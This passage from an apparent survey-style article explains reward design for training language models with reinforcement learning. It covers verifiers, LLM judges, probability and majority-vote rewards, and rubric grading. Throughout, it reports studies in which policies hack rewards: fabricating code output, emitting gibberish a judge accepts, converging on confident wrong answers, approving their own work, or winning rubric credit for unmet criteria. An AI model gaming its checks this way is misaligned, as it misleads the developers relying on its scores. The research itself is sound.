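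Early in training, an honest attempt at a problem succeeded about 20% of the time, while a response with the keyword always earned the reward. Both policies learned the keywords, but the effect on the rest of the response depended on the keyword. After the polite opening, the models usually worked through the problem as before. With the name of the programming language, they wrote something that looked like code and made up its output. Once nearly every response earned the reward, the groups no longer contained differences in reward to learn from. For answers within 10%, the false positive rate reached nearly 1 by about the 50th update.

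Egashira and colleagues summarize the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect verifier would give to the starting model's responses that contain the trigger. A negative value means that these responses are usually worse than the others. They trained models with 51 different three-word triggers. Among common triggers, those with a negative value led to collapse and those with a positive value led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear during training and did little harm.

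The error rate before training can therefore mislead. When the researchers accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, the initial false positive rate fell, but the trained models did worse. The same flaw can also harm some models and not others. A model that had already gone through instruction training never wrote the name of the programming language, so the checker that had ruined the other models did not harm it.

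A policy can work around false negatives as long as the verifier accepts some form of the correct answer. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, the OLMo model learned to confuse the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic. But rewording doesn't help if the verifier rejects every answer in a whole subject.

The planted errors were simpler than those of a real judge, but the same three outcomes appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

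### A more accurate judge that failed in training

Huang and colleagues saw a collapse with a judge whose errors nobody had introduced on purpose. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge on about 20,000 examples, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 on responses that a checker had rejected. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter policy, with the checker grading responses first and the judge reviewing the ones it rejected.

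After about 450 updates, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped, while the policy's accuracy, as assessed by GPT-4o, fell steeply toward the end of the run. The policy had learned to answer with a single character or a long string of gibberish. Even the best version from this run averaged only 55.6% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the checker alone and 57.3% for the checker with the judge before fine-tuning. On a graduate-level general science test, training with the fine-tuned judge lowered the policy's score from 36.4% to 35.9%, while training with the checker alone raised it to 41.4%.

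Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate on ordinary answers but also more likely to accept junk. Its acceptance rate for confident-sounding openings rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. The original judge was already easy to fool, but the policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover how. If so, a stronger policy might.

Gupta and Joshi list collapses similar to those of the step scorers described earlier. With one susceptible judge, 94.26% of a policy's outputs became the same stock phrase. With another, 5 of 10 runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty responses that became fixed within about 170 updates.

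### What the remedies achieve

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Checker first, then a general-purpose judge | +2.3 points over the checker | 25.7% more training time |
| Checker first, then TinyV | +2.6 and +2.8 points over the checker | 6% more time; false positive rate unreported |
| Judge that only classifies | Reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's | Tested in one training run |
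| Judge hardened against known junk | Mean false positives fell from 655 to 42 over ten runs | New junk still succeeds 8.75% to 31% of the time |
| Noise correction | +1.2 to +2.8 points over a checker | Needs error rates; untested on errors the policy can trigger |
| Perfect checker on some updates | Every tenth prevents most plateaus, every second prevents collapse | Needs a perfect checker |

A hybrid verifier combines a checker and a judge. When a checker accepts a mathematics answer, the answer is almost always right, so the judge needs to review only the answers the checker rejects. This saves computation and recovers correct answers in unusual forms. It doesn't protect against junk, because the checker rejects junk and passes it to the judge. The collapse in Huang and colleagues' experiment happened with a hybrid verifier of this kind.

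Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, to recognize correct answers that a checker has rejected. They first examined how such rejections waste training data. At one point early in training, the checker found no correct response for 50% of the questions, while larger language models found none for only 35%. The 15% of questions on which they differed could have contributed to the update.

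Training with TinyV raised the average score on four benchmarks from 51.82% to 54.46% for one model and from 57.17% to 59.97% for another. Much of this gain came from a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions whose answers are hard to verify. On the other three, the average rose by only 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. The researchers graded those three with the rule-based checker, which may have hidden some improvement.

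Some judges classify responses without writing out their reasoning. Huang and colleagues tested two of these, from a family called xVerify, and in the results they highlight, neither accepted more than 1.1% of any kind of junk. They suggest that written reasoning gives a misleading response more chances to influence the verdict. A policy they trained with the larger xVerify model showed no sign of hacking and reached 21.7% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, compared with 15.3% for one trained with the checker alone. The failed judge was smaller and had different training data, so the lack of written reasoning may not explain the whole difference. In a separate study that Gupta and Joshi cite, xVerify improved on a rule-based reward by only 0.8 points.

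Researchers can also search for junk that a judge accepts and fine-tune the judge to reject it. In the experiment behind the table, this prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge on two datasets. Another team trained a judge to reject solutions cut off after the beginning, which reduced its acceptance of known junk to 0.1%, but they did not use the judge in reinforcement learning.

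Noise correction changes the update and leaves the verifier as it is. If the error rates are known, the reward r can be replaced with

corrected reward = (r − FP) / J

Under this formula, correct responses receive an average reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. For the MATH-500 judge, the corrected reward is +1.32 for an acceptance and −0.67 for a rejection. A small J makes these values large and the updates noisy. GRPO would cancel this correction because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Published methods therefore apply their corrections after this normalization.

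*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) describes one such method, which estimates a single pair of error rates from a small labeled sample and uses it for every question. The method requires J to be above zero. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics with reward models as verifiers. But a single estimate becomes outdated when a policy learns to trigger false positives. Egashira and colleagues say that Cai and colleagues' correction effectively changes the learning rate, which could make up for a slow start but couldn't stop a policy from learning the wrong behavior.

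Another response is to trust only the verifier's rejections. When a quarter of the responses are correct, about 92% of the MATH-500 judge's rejections are right, but only 45% of its acceptances are. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes using the rejections of such verifiers as trusted counterexamples and treating accepted responses as unlabeled. Training that rewards accepted responses directly reinforces any shortcut that gets past the verifier.

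### Judge scores between 0 and 1

A judge can also return a score that reflects how sure it is. Su and colleagues proposed this for free-form answers in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025). Their judge compares a response with an expert's reference answer, and the reward is based on the probability the judge assigns to the verdict "correct." An uncertain judge can then give a score near 0.5 instead of full reward or none.

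Suppose the reference answer is that ice floats because its molecules form an open lattice, which makes it less dense than water. The scores below are invented, and the binary reward is 1 for scores above 0.5.

| Response | Soft score | Advantage | Binary reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the lattice and the lower density | 0.95 | +1.41 | 1 | +1 |
| Gives only the lower density | 0.55 | +0.16 | 1 | +1 |
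| Says that water expands when it freezes | 0.45 | −0.16 | 0 | −1 |
| Says that ice contains trapped air | 0.05 | −1.41 | 0 | −1 |

The two middle responses are about equally good. The binary reward gives one full credit and the other none, while the soft score gives both a small advantage and favors the complete answer.

A judge's confidence that an answer is correct can work as partial credit, but it doesn't measure how much of the answer is right. A clearly incomplete answer may score near zero even if most of it is right. A vague answer may score 0.5 because its meaning is unclear.

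When every response is wrong, group normalization magnifies small differences in soft scores, even differences that come only from wording. The same happens with other partial credit. Cai and colleagues note that many systems reduce rewards to 0 and 1 to make the verifier harder to exploit, but that this leads to more false positives and false negatives.

Egashira and colleagues' near-miss results show that a verifier can hurt training by giving too much reward to almost-correct answers. When any answer within 10% earned full reward, both models in the table finished well below their clean accuracy. The instruction-trained model could already produce nearly correct answers, and its accuracy fell during training at every tolerance tested except the smallest, 0.01%. A soft score below 1 for near misses would still give the exact answer more reward, but only in groups where the policy finds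 it.

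## Rewards taken from the model's own probabilities and votes

Checkers reject correct answers in unfamiliar forms, and policies learn to exploit judges, so some researchers train without a verifier. If they have a reference answer, they reward reasoning that makes it more probable. Otherwise, they base the reward on agreement among the policy's responses, its confidence, or the grades it gives its own work.

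### The probability of the reference answer

VeriFree, one of the baselines in the milestone experiments, comes from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*. It computes the reward in three steps:

1. The policy writes its reasoning and stops where its answer would begin.
2. A program appends the reference answer from the dataset.
3. The policy reads the combined text once and assigns a probability to each token of the reference answer. The product of these probabilities is the reward.

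The reward doesn't depend on the policy's own answer, so that answer doesn't need to be verified. The extra reading step takes little compute because the policy doesn't generate any text during it.

If only one answer is correct, this reward has the same average as the reward from an exact-match checker. Suppose that some reasoning leaves the policy with a 0.6 chance of writing the reference answer. With a checker, the policy would sample an answer and earn 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, or 0.6 on average. VeriFree gives it 0.6 directly. In general, for a given question and reasoning,

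average exact-match reward = sum over all answers of P(answer) × (1 if it equals the reference, otherwise 0) = P(reference answer)

The average update is therefore the same as in exact-match RLVR. VeriFree removes the randomness from sampling an answer, and Zhou and colleagues prove that its updates vary no more than those of exact-match RLVR.

The update has two parts. One makes reasoning more likely when its reward is above the average for the question. The other trains the policy to write the reference answer after that reasoning, with a weight equal to the reward. The weight matters when the reasoning is wrong. For example, if the policy reasons that 7 apples remain but the correct answer is 6, an unweighted update would still train it to write 6 after that reasoning.

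Zhou and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. They compared VeriFree with training on rewards from a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that was given the reference answer. The table gives accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects.

| Model size | Before training | Judge | VeriFree |
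|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 33.3% | 47.0% | 46.9% |
| 4 billion | 47.2% | 63.0% | 63.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.8% | 65.9% | 67.2% |

VeriFree roughly matched the judge without running a second model. But the method suits short answers, because they leave little room for different wording.

### Credit for narrowing the options

A probability can also reward reasoning that rules out some wrong answers without settling on the right one. Suppose the question is which planet spins on its side, the reference answer is Uranus, and the policy is equally likely to choose any planet its reasoning hasn't ruled out.

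| Reasoning | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Concludes that it is Neptune | 0 | −1.18 |
| Narrows it to the four giant planets | 0.25 | −0.51 |
| Narrows it to Uranus and Neptune | 0.5 | +0.17 |
| Identifies Uranus | 1 | +1.52 |

An exact-match checker would give the third response 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the group contained only the first three responses, all of them would get 0 in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of cases, and the policy would learn nothing, but the probabilities would still rank the three. These probabilities measure the same thing as the success shares used to score steps, but only at the end of the reasoning and without sampling continuations.

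The credit the reasoning earns also depends on which of the remaining options the scoring model rates as more likely. *BOW* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies to reason about the next word of a text. A separate, frozen scoring model reads only this reasoning and assigns a probability to the actual next word. If it also had the text, it could predict the word without using the reasoning.

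In one example, the text stops after a dehydrated marathon runner grabs "a bottle of", and the policy lists water, sports drinks, juice and electrolyte solution as possible continuations. A Llama scorer gave "water" a probability of 76% and "juice" 0.2%, while a Qwen scorer gave "water" more than 99.9%. The list would therefore earn most of the credit if the text continued with "water" and almost none if it continued with "juice." Shen and colleagues used the Llama model as their default scorer because its probabilities were less concentrated.

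### Averaging the token probabilities

When the reward is the product of the token probabilities in the reference answer, one token can change it greatly. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, give the example of a three-token reference answer with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one line of reasoning and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, so the second reward is five times the first. The first token may be unlikely only because the policy would have used a synonym. RLPR instead uses the mean probability as the reward, which is 0.537 in the first case and 0.550 in the second.

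RLPR also subtracts the score that the reference answer gets with no reasoning, and replaces negative results with zero. If negative results were kept, GRPO would cancel the subtraction, because the amount is the same for every response to a question. The subtraction therefore matters only when the result would be negative. Reasoning that makes the answer less probable gets zero, however much it lowers the probability. Finally, RLPR skips questions whose responses all score about the same.

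To test the reward, Yu and colleagues had people mark responses as correct or incorrect. They then measured how often a correct response scored higher than an incorrect one to the same question, where 0.5 is chance. On general questions, Gupta and Joshi report about 0.90 for RLPR, 0.69 for a trained judge and 0.61 for a rule-based checker. On mathematics, the rule-based checker already reached 0.95. The test used only 50 questions from each of two datasets.

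Yu and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics. The table compares its average score on seven benchmarks with those of models trained in other ways.

| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 40.9% |
| VeriFree | 49.4% |
| Trained judge | 52.0% |
| Rule-based checker | 52.6% |
| RLPR | 53.6% |

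Replacing the mean with the product lowered accuracy on TheoremQA, a benchmark of university-level science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the starting model's 41.4%. VeriFree did worse here than in Zhou and colleagues' own comparison, but the two studies used different starting models, and Yu and colleagues found that VeriFree was sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Gupta and Joshi also warn that the same method gets different scores in papers that use different graders for the final evaluation.

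The mean also has a weakness, because it is no longer the probability of a correct answer. If the reference is "the reaction is not spontaneous," reasoning that points to the opposite conclusion mainly lowers the probability of "not," while the other words contribute almost as much as before.

### Correct answers in other words

All these rewards favor the wording of the reference. Suppose the reference answer is 8/5 and, after some sound reasoning, the policy would write 1.6 with probability 0.7, 8/5 with probability 0.25 and a wrong answer with probability 0.05. A perfect verifier would give this reasoning an average reward of 0.95, while VeriFree gives it 0.25. Gupta and Joshi describe this as exchanging a judge's false positives for the false negatives of exact matching.

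The damage is smaller than it looks from these numbers if every response to the question is equally likely to give the answer as 1.6, because comparing responses within the group removes a shared penalty. The damage is larger when responses differ, because reasoning in fractions would then score higher than equally good reasoning in decimals.

Zhou and colleagues found that adding equivalent forms of the reference answers to a mathematics training set improved accuracy only slightly. But a mathematical answer can be written in far fewer ways than a paragraph of advice. Gupta and Joshi report that probability rewards, including RLPR's, still give too little credit to correct paraphrases.

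### Long reference answers

The product of the reference answer's token probabilities becomes useless as a reward for long answers, even if the policy predicts each token well. If a reference proof has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, the product is 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. VeriFree does not divide rewards by their standard deviation, so differences between such tiny numbers have almost no effect on the update.

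The usual remedy is to reward the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. The proof then scores −21, and raising one token's probability from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 1.6. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes log-probabilities as generally more practical for long references. *GeneralThinker* (2026) uses them to give graded scores instead of a verifier's binary verdicts.

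*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents JEPO, a method designed for answers such as proofs. JEPO averages the probabilities of the reference answer over several lines of reasoning before taking the logarithm. If two attempts give the reference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.005, the logarithm of the average is −1.38, while the average of the two logarithms is −3.00. This penalizes a failed attempt less when another attempt succeeds. JEPO also trains the policy to write the reference answer after its own reasoning.

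Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared these rewards on short and long answers. For long answers, they measured perplexity, which is lower when the policy assigns higher probabilities to the reference text. The table shows the results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematical proofs. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the reference proofs without reasoning first.

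| Training | Perplexity | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.27 | 226 |
| Probability, as in VeriFree | 3.27 | 225 |
| Log-probability | 2.77 | 5 |
| JEPO | 2.78 | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.77 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward. The log-probability reward did as well as supervised fine-tuning, but only because the model stopped reasoning, leaving just five tokens that were mostly formatting. Results were similar on general instructions with long answers.

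Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, shorter reasoning tended to go with a higher log-probability for the reference, which explains why training initially favored shorter reasoning. Penalizing short reasoning or distance from the starting model kept the reasoning long but hurt performance. On short mathematical answers, the reasoning also shrank at first but then recovered its length.

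Tang and colleagues found that JEPO eventually beat supervised fine-tuning on proofs. They trained for about ten times as long, with larger batches, so reasoning may help with long answers when training uses much more compute. Both studies measured how well the policy predicts existing proofs, which is weak evidence about whether it can write correct ones.

Another difficulty is that typically only 2% to 3% of the tokens in a long reference answer depend noticeably on the reasoning, as Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) report in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*. Suppose that good reasoning raises the probability of 5 tokens in a 200-token answer from 0.3 to 0.8. The mean token probability rises by 5 × 0.5 / 200 = 0.0125. If the other 195 probabilities each vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, they add noise of about 0.007 to the mean. In a 2,000-token answer with the same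 5 informative tokens, the gain is 0.00125, which is smaller than the noise of about 0.0022.

Their method compares the probabilities of each reference token across the sampled responses and gives more weight to tokens whose probabilities vary most. On four datasets, from revising scientific papers to analyzing contracts, it outperformed the baselines. But it only ranks responses within a group. When asked to revise a paragraph, the policy sometimes produced groups in which no response made a meaningful change, and GRPO still rewarded the best response in each. This eventually led to collapse, so the researchers added a test of basic requirements that a group must pass before it counts.

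### Majority votes as labels

When a question has no reference answer, the policy's most common answer can take its place. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the policy answers each question many times, and every response that gives the most common answer gets a reward of 1. Training can use the test questions, since it doesn't need their reference answers.

Gupta and Joshi report that only 37% of TTRL's majority labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. A wrong answer should usually get a reward of 0, and it does even when the label is also wrong, as long as the answer and the label differ.

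Suppose the policy gives 16 wrong responses to a hard question. Two agree on 15, and the other 14 are all different, so 15 becomes the label because it is the most common answer. Two responses wrongly get a reward of 1 and 14 rightly get 0, which makes 87.5% of the rewards correct. If 63% of questions look like this and the other 37% have correct labels, the share of correct rewards is 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.875, or 92%.

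The rewards are worse than this figure suggests. Both responses that received a positive reward on the hard question were wrong, and GRPO would give each an advantage of +2.65. The method depends on questions where the majority answer is right more often than a single response.

The gains can be large on small sets of questions. TTRL raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, a general Qwen model scored 82.1% on MATH-500 when trained with TTRL on that benchmark's questions, compared with 76.5% when trained with a rule-based checker on general questions. On the four benchmarks outside mathematics, the TTRL-trained model averaged 50.5% and the checker-trained model averaged 54.7%.

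### How agreement replaces accuracy

A model can maximize a majority-vote reward by giving the same answer every time, whether or not it is right. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and various others the rest of the time. Training makes the wrong answer more likely, so the average reward climbs from 0.4 toward 1 while accuracy falls from 30% toward zero.

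The protection that scattered wrong answers provided also disappears. If all 16 responses to the hard question come to agree on the wrong answer, 15, every reward is wrong. The share of correct rewards then falls toward the share of correct labels.

Gupta and Joshi describe this in training on a large set of questions. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. In another study, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose. The study that included the majority-vote run tested several rewards taken from the model itself. With each one, training first concentrated probability on answers the model already favored and then collapsed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings.

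Average accuracy can fail to show the damage at first. After training with majority votes, three models in one study could no longer solve 21.6% of the problems they could solve before and gained only 0.7%, yet their first-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose. This can happen because a rise from 60% to 100% correct on one problem offsets a fall from 40% to zero on another.

Rewarding confidence has the same weakness. The policy earns more by concentrating its probability on a few tokens, and those tokens can be wrong. One experiment compared two scorers, a frozen copy of the model and one that was updated along with the policy. The policy exploited the frozen scorer after about 100 steps but did not exploit the updated one during the 150-step run. In longer runs elsewhere, updated scorers failed too.

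Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite theoretical work explaining that such rewards can improve a model only up to a point, because they can make it more likely to use what it already knows but add no information. If the starting model never produces the right answer, neither agreement nor confidence can reveal it.

### A model that judges its own work

In *Soft-SVeRL*, the policy responds to prompts with several explicit requirements, such as length limits and words to avoid. It then judges whether its response meets each requirement, and the reward depends on how many it counts as met. The researchers measured actual performance on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

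The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% after 400 steps of judging itself. It drifted toward answering yes to almost every requirement. With a separate judge, training can raise the policy's reward only by changing its responses, but when the same parameters also produce the verdicts, training can raise the reward by making the model approve more. A shared model also tends to be too lenient about its own habitual mistakes, because whatever leads it to make them also leads it to judge them plausible.

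As safeguards, the researchers trained the model's verdicts on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses, took eight votes on each requirement, and penalized approvals in responses that failed overall. With these safeguards, the model reached 77.02% after 100 steps.

When the researchers used a fixed copy of the starting model as the judge, training did not improve the model, which scored 73.83% after 200 steps. An external judge with 120 billion parameters raised the same model's score to 85.00% after 500 steps, and a rule-based checker raised it to 88.92%. The comparison is imprecise because the training lengths differ, but self-judging probably can't improve a model much, even without collapse.

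### How much outside checking restores stability

Self-generated rewards need some check against the truth, but a small one can be enough. One method takes the majority answer and rewards it only if it is proved in Lean. Gupta and Joshi report that this matched training on true answers for three models. One model averaged 35.40% over nine benchmarks with the Lean check and 35.56% with true answers. The method first translates each answer into a formal statement, and when the translation and proof both succeed, the answer is right 84.5% of the time.

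Another study in the survey obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented collapse when the researchers deliberately selected which problems to label, but not when they picked them at random. A correct label reverses the direction of the update when the majority answer is wrong, but on randomly picked problems the majority is often already right.

The outside signal doesn't have to be very accurate if it adjusts the vote rather than replacing it. In a third study, only 25% to 39% of the answers that a tool-based verifier accepted were correct. Giving the accepted answers extra weight in the vote still beat ordinary majority voting on all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but discarding every answer the verifier rejected made results worse.

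Researchers have also tried to stabilize training without any outside signal. These methods delay collapse but cannot correct a majority that is consistently wrong.

### Random rewards and contaminated benchmarks

Some of the reported gains may have little to do with the reward. Random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards. A random reward contains no information about the response, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that the updates from random rewards average zero. Something else in the training or the evaluation must explain the improvement.

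Gupta and Joshi give three competing explanations. The first is that the limit on update size cuts off some random changes more than others, which leaves a net push toward the model's existing habits. One of this model's habits is reasoning in the style of computer code, which happens to help with mathematics.

The second is contamination, meaning the model saw the benchmark during pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new benchmark the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. On the 2025 AIME, held after the model's release, the gains from random rewards largely disappeared.

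The third explanation is that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of model family. Its proponents calculate that the limit on updates has too small an effect to explain the gains. They also observed improvements in models outside the Qwen family, which contamination of one model can't account for. The studies used different prompts, models and training settings, so the dispute remains open.

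The debate weakens the evidence for majority voting in particular. TTRL raised the same Qwen mathematics model's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, which Gupta and Joshi list among the benchmarks that contamination may affect. If random rewards can improve this model so much, its gains from TTRL don't show that the votes supplied useful information. A convincing test would include a random-reward run for comparison, a model from another family and problems written after the model's training data was collected.

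Few studies meet this standard. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Yu and colleagues also tested RLPR on two other model families, but did not include a random-reward run for them. RLPR raised a Llama model's average over the seven benchmarks from 35.6% to 42.3% and a Gemma model's from 19.9% to 26.0%. Both gains were larger than those from a rule-based checker.

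## Grading open-ended answers against rubrics

Good long answers to medical or scientific questions can differ too much for their quality to be measured by a majority vote or the probability of one reference text. Developers can instead list what a good response should contain and have a judge mark each item. This rubric gives partial credit because a response that meets three criteria scores higher than one that meets two. Training can still go wrong if the judge gives credit for criteria that a response doesn't meet, or if the list leaves out something important.

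Researchers used rubrics for evaluation before they used them for training. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes how instructions for judges became more detailed until each prompt had its own list of criteria. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. Safety training had already used written criteria. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment, a model applies written principles, so developers can revise them without collecting new human preferences.

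### How a rubric becomes a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train models with GRPO. They gave a language model each question with its reference answer and asked it to write 7 to 20 criteria. The criteria had to reflect expert knowledge, cover several aspects of quality, and make sense on their own, so that a judge could mark each one without specialist knowledge. The model also labeled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a likely error). The researchers produced rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions.

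During training, the policy receives only the question, while the judge receives the question, the response and the rubric. In explicit scoring, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program computes

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3 and a pitfall 0.9. Pitfall criteria are worded positively, so a response earns the weight by avoiding the error. If a rubric has only one criterion and a program can check it, the reward is the same as in ordinary RLVR.

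In holistic scoring, the judge receives the same criteria and labels but returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. The rating reflects the judge's own weighting of each failure, so developers don't have to tune the weights, but they can no longer trace a score to particular criteria.

### Partial credit in one medical answer

One question in the medical dataset concerns a 65-kilogram patient with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood. It asks how much sodium bicarbonate the patient should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends giving only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly can cause harm.

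The table adapts five of the dataset's seven criteria for this question. The response is invented. It does the calculation and advises a cautious partial dose, but doesn't specify its size.

| Criterion | Label | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the full requirement as 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 mEq | Essential | 1.0 | Yes |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours | Essential | 1.0 | No |
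| Explains that a partial dose avoids overcorrection | Important | 0.7 | Yes |
| Notes that the patient's test results show severe acidosis | Optional | 0.3 | No |
| Does not recommend the full amount without warning of the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 | Yes |

The response earns (1.0 + 0.7 + 0.9) / 3.9 = 0.67. A program that checked only the recommended dose would give it nothing. The next table compares the two rewards when GRPO puts this response in a group with three others:

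| Response | Rubric score | Advantage from the rubric | Advantage from checking the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets all five criteria | 1.00 | +1.41 | +1 |
| Gives the right dose and the reasons, but no calculation or severity | 0.67 | 0 | +1 |
| Gives the calculation and the reasons, but no dose | 0.67 | 0 | −1 |
| Recommends all 780 mEq without a warning, but notes the severity | 0.33 | −1.41 | −1 |

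The rubric ranks the cautious but incomplete response above the dangerous one, while both fail the dose check. But the rubric gives the response with no dose the same score as one with the right dose. In a weighted sum, credit for other criteria can make up for failing to answer the question.

### Gains in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Holistic scoring with rubrics worked best overall. They report relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) over training with a judge that rated responses from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Writing a rubric for each question worked better than applying the same generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, to every question.

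GPT-4o-mini also graded the trained models on HealthBench, so some of the 31% may come from the models learning what kinds of answers it tends to score highly. The GPQA result is less vulnerable to this because the questions have fixed answers.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
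| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge without a rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge comparing the response with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Writing the rubrics without reference answers lowered the score by 3.9 percentage points, which removed nearly all of the advantage over a judge that compared each response with a reference answer. Most of the benefit in the best result therefore depends on someone supplying good reference answers, even though the judge no longer compares responses with them. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics made up only part of the difference. In a separate comparison without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, while those from five other models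 led to scores between 31.1% and 32.7%.

The range of criteria mattered more than their weights. A policy trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for one trained on the essential criteria alone. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, and removing the pitfall criteria left it at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that the pitfall criteria had no effect because a language model has trouble anticipating the errors a policy will make.

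Rubrics can draw on documents as well as reference answers. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents that the policy had no access to. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way reached 71.7% of the maximum reward on new rubrics. Rubrics can also supplement a final-answer reward on checkable tasks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes an experiment in which combining answer checks for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either reward alone.

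### Credit for criteria the response does not meet

A rubric score can rise because responses are improving, or because the policy is learning to get credit from the judge for criteria its responses don't meet. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by grading the same responses with a training judge and a panel of stronger judges not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6).

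Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science prompts, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as a strong one. The four runs differed only in the judge and the prompts. On the starting model's responses, the weak judge agreed with a panel's majority verdict on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92.1% in both subjects.

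Every 25 updates, the researchers tested the policy on 300 prompts in each subject and looked for newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge now marked as met but had marked as not met 25 updates earlier. They counted a new credit as wrong only if all three panel judges rejected it:

exploitation rate = weight of the new credits that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

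This rate covers only new credits, so it shows what the policy has recently learned to get credit for, not the error rate over the whole rubric.

| Training judge | Subject | Share of new credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

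By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two-thirds of the newly rewarded weight went to criteria that no judge on the panel considered met. The training reward kept rising, but the reward computed from the panel's verdicts leveled off. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 percentage points, so using a larger policy did not avoid the problem.

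HealthBench scores, which use a different grader and physicians' rubrics, support this interpretation. With the weak judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates, then fell to 0.277 by update 450. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and was still 0.316 at the end. Training with the weak judge therefore produced a real improvement before it began to make the model worse.

The panel can also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and science experts on 200 other prompts. On a measure that combines accuracy on met and unmet criteria, the panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak one about 75. The strong judge was therefore about as reliable as the panel when compared with human experts. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between runs.

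### How judges come to give too much credit

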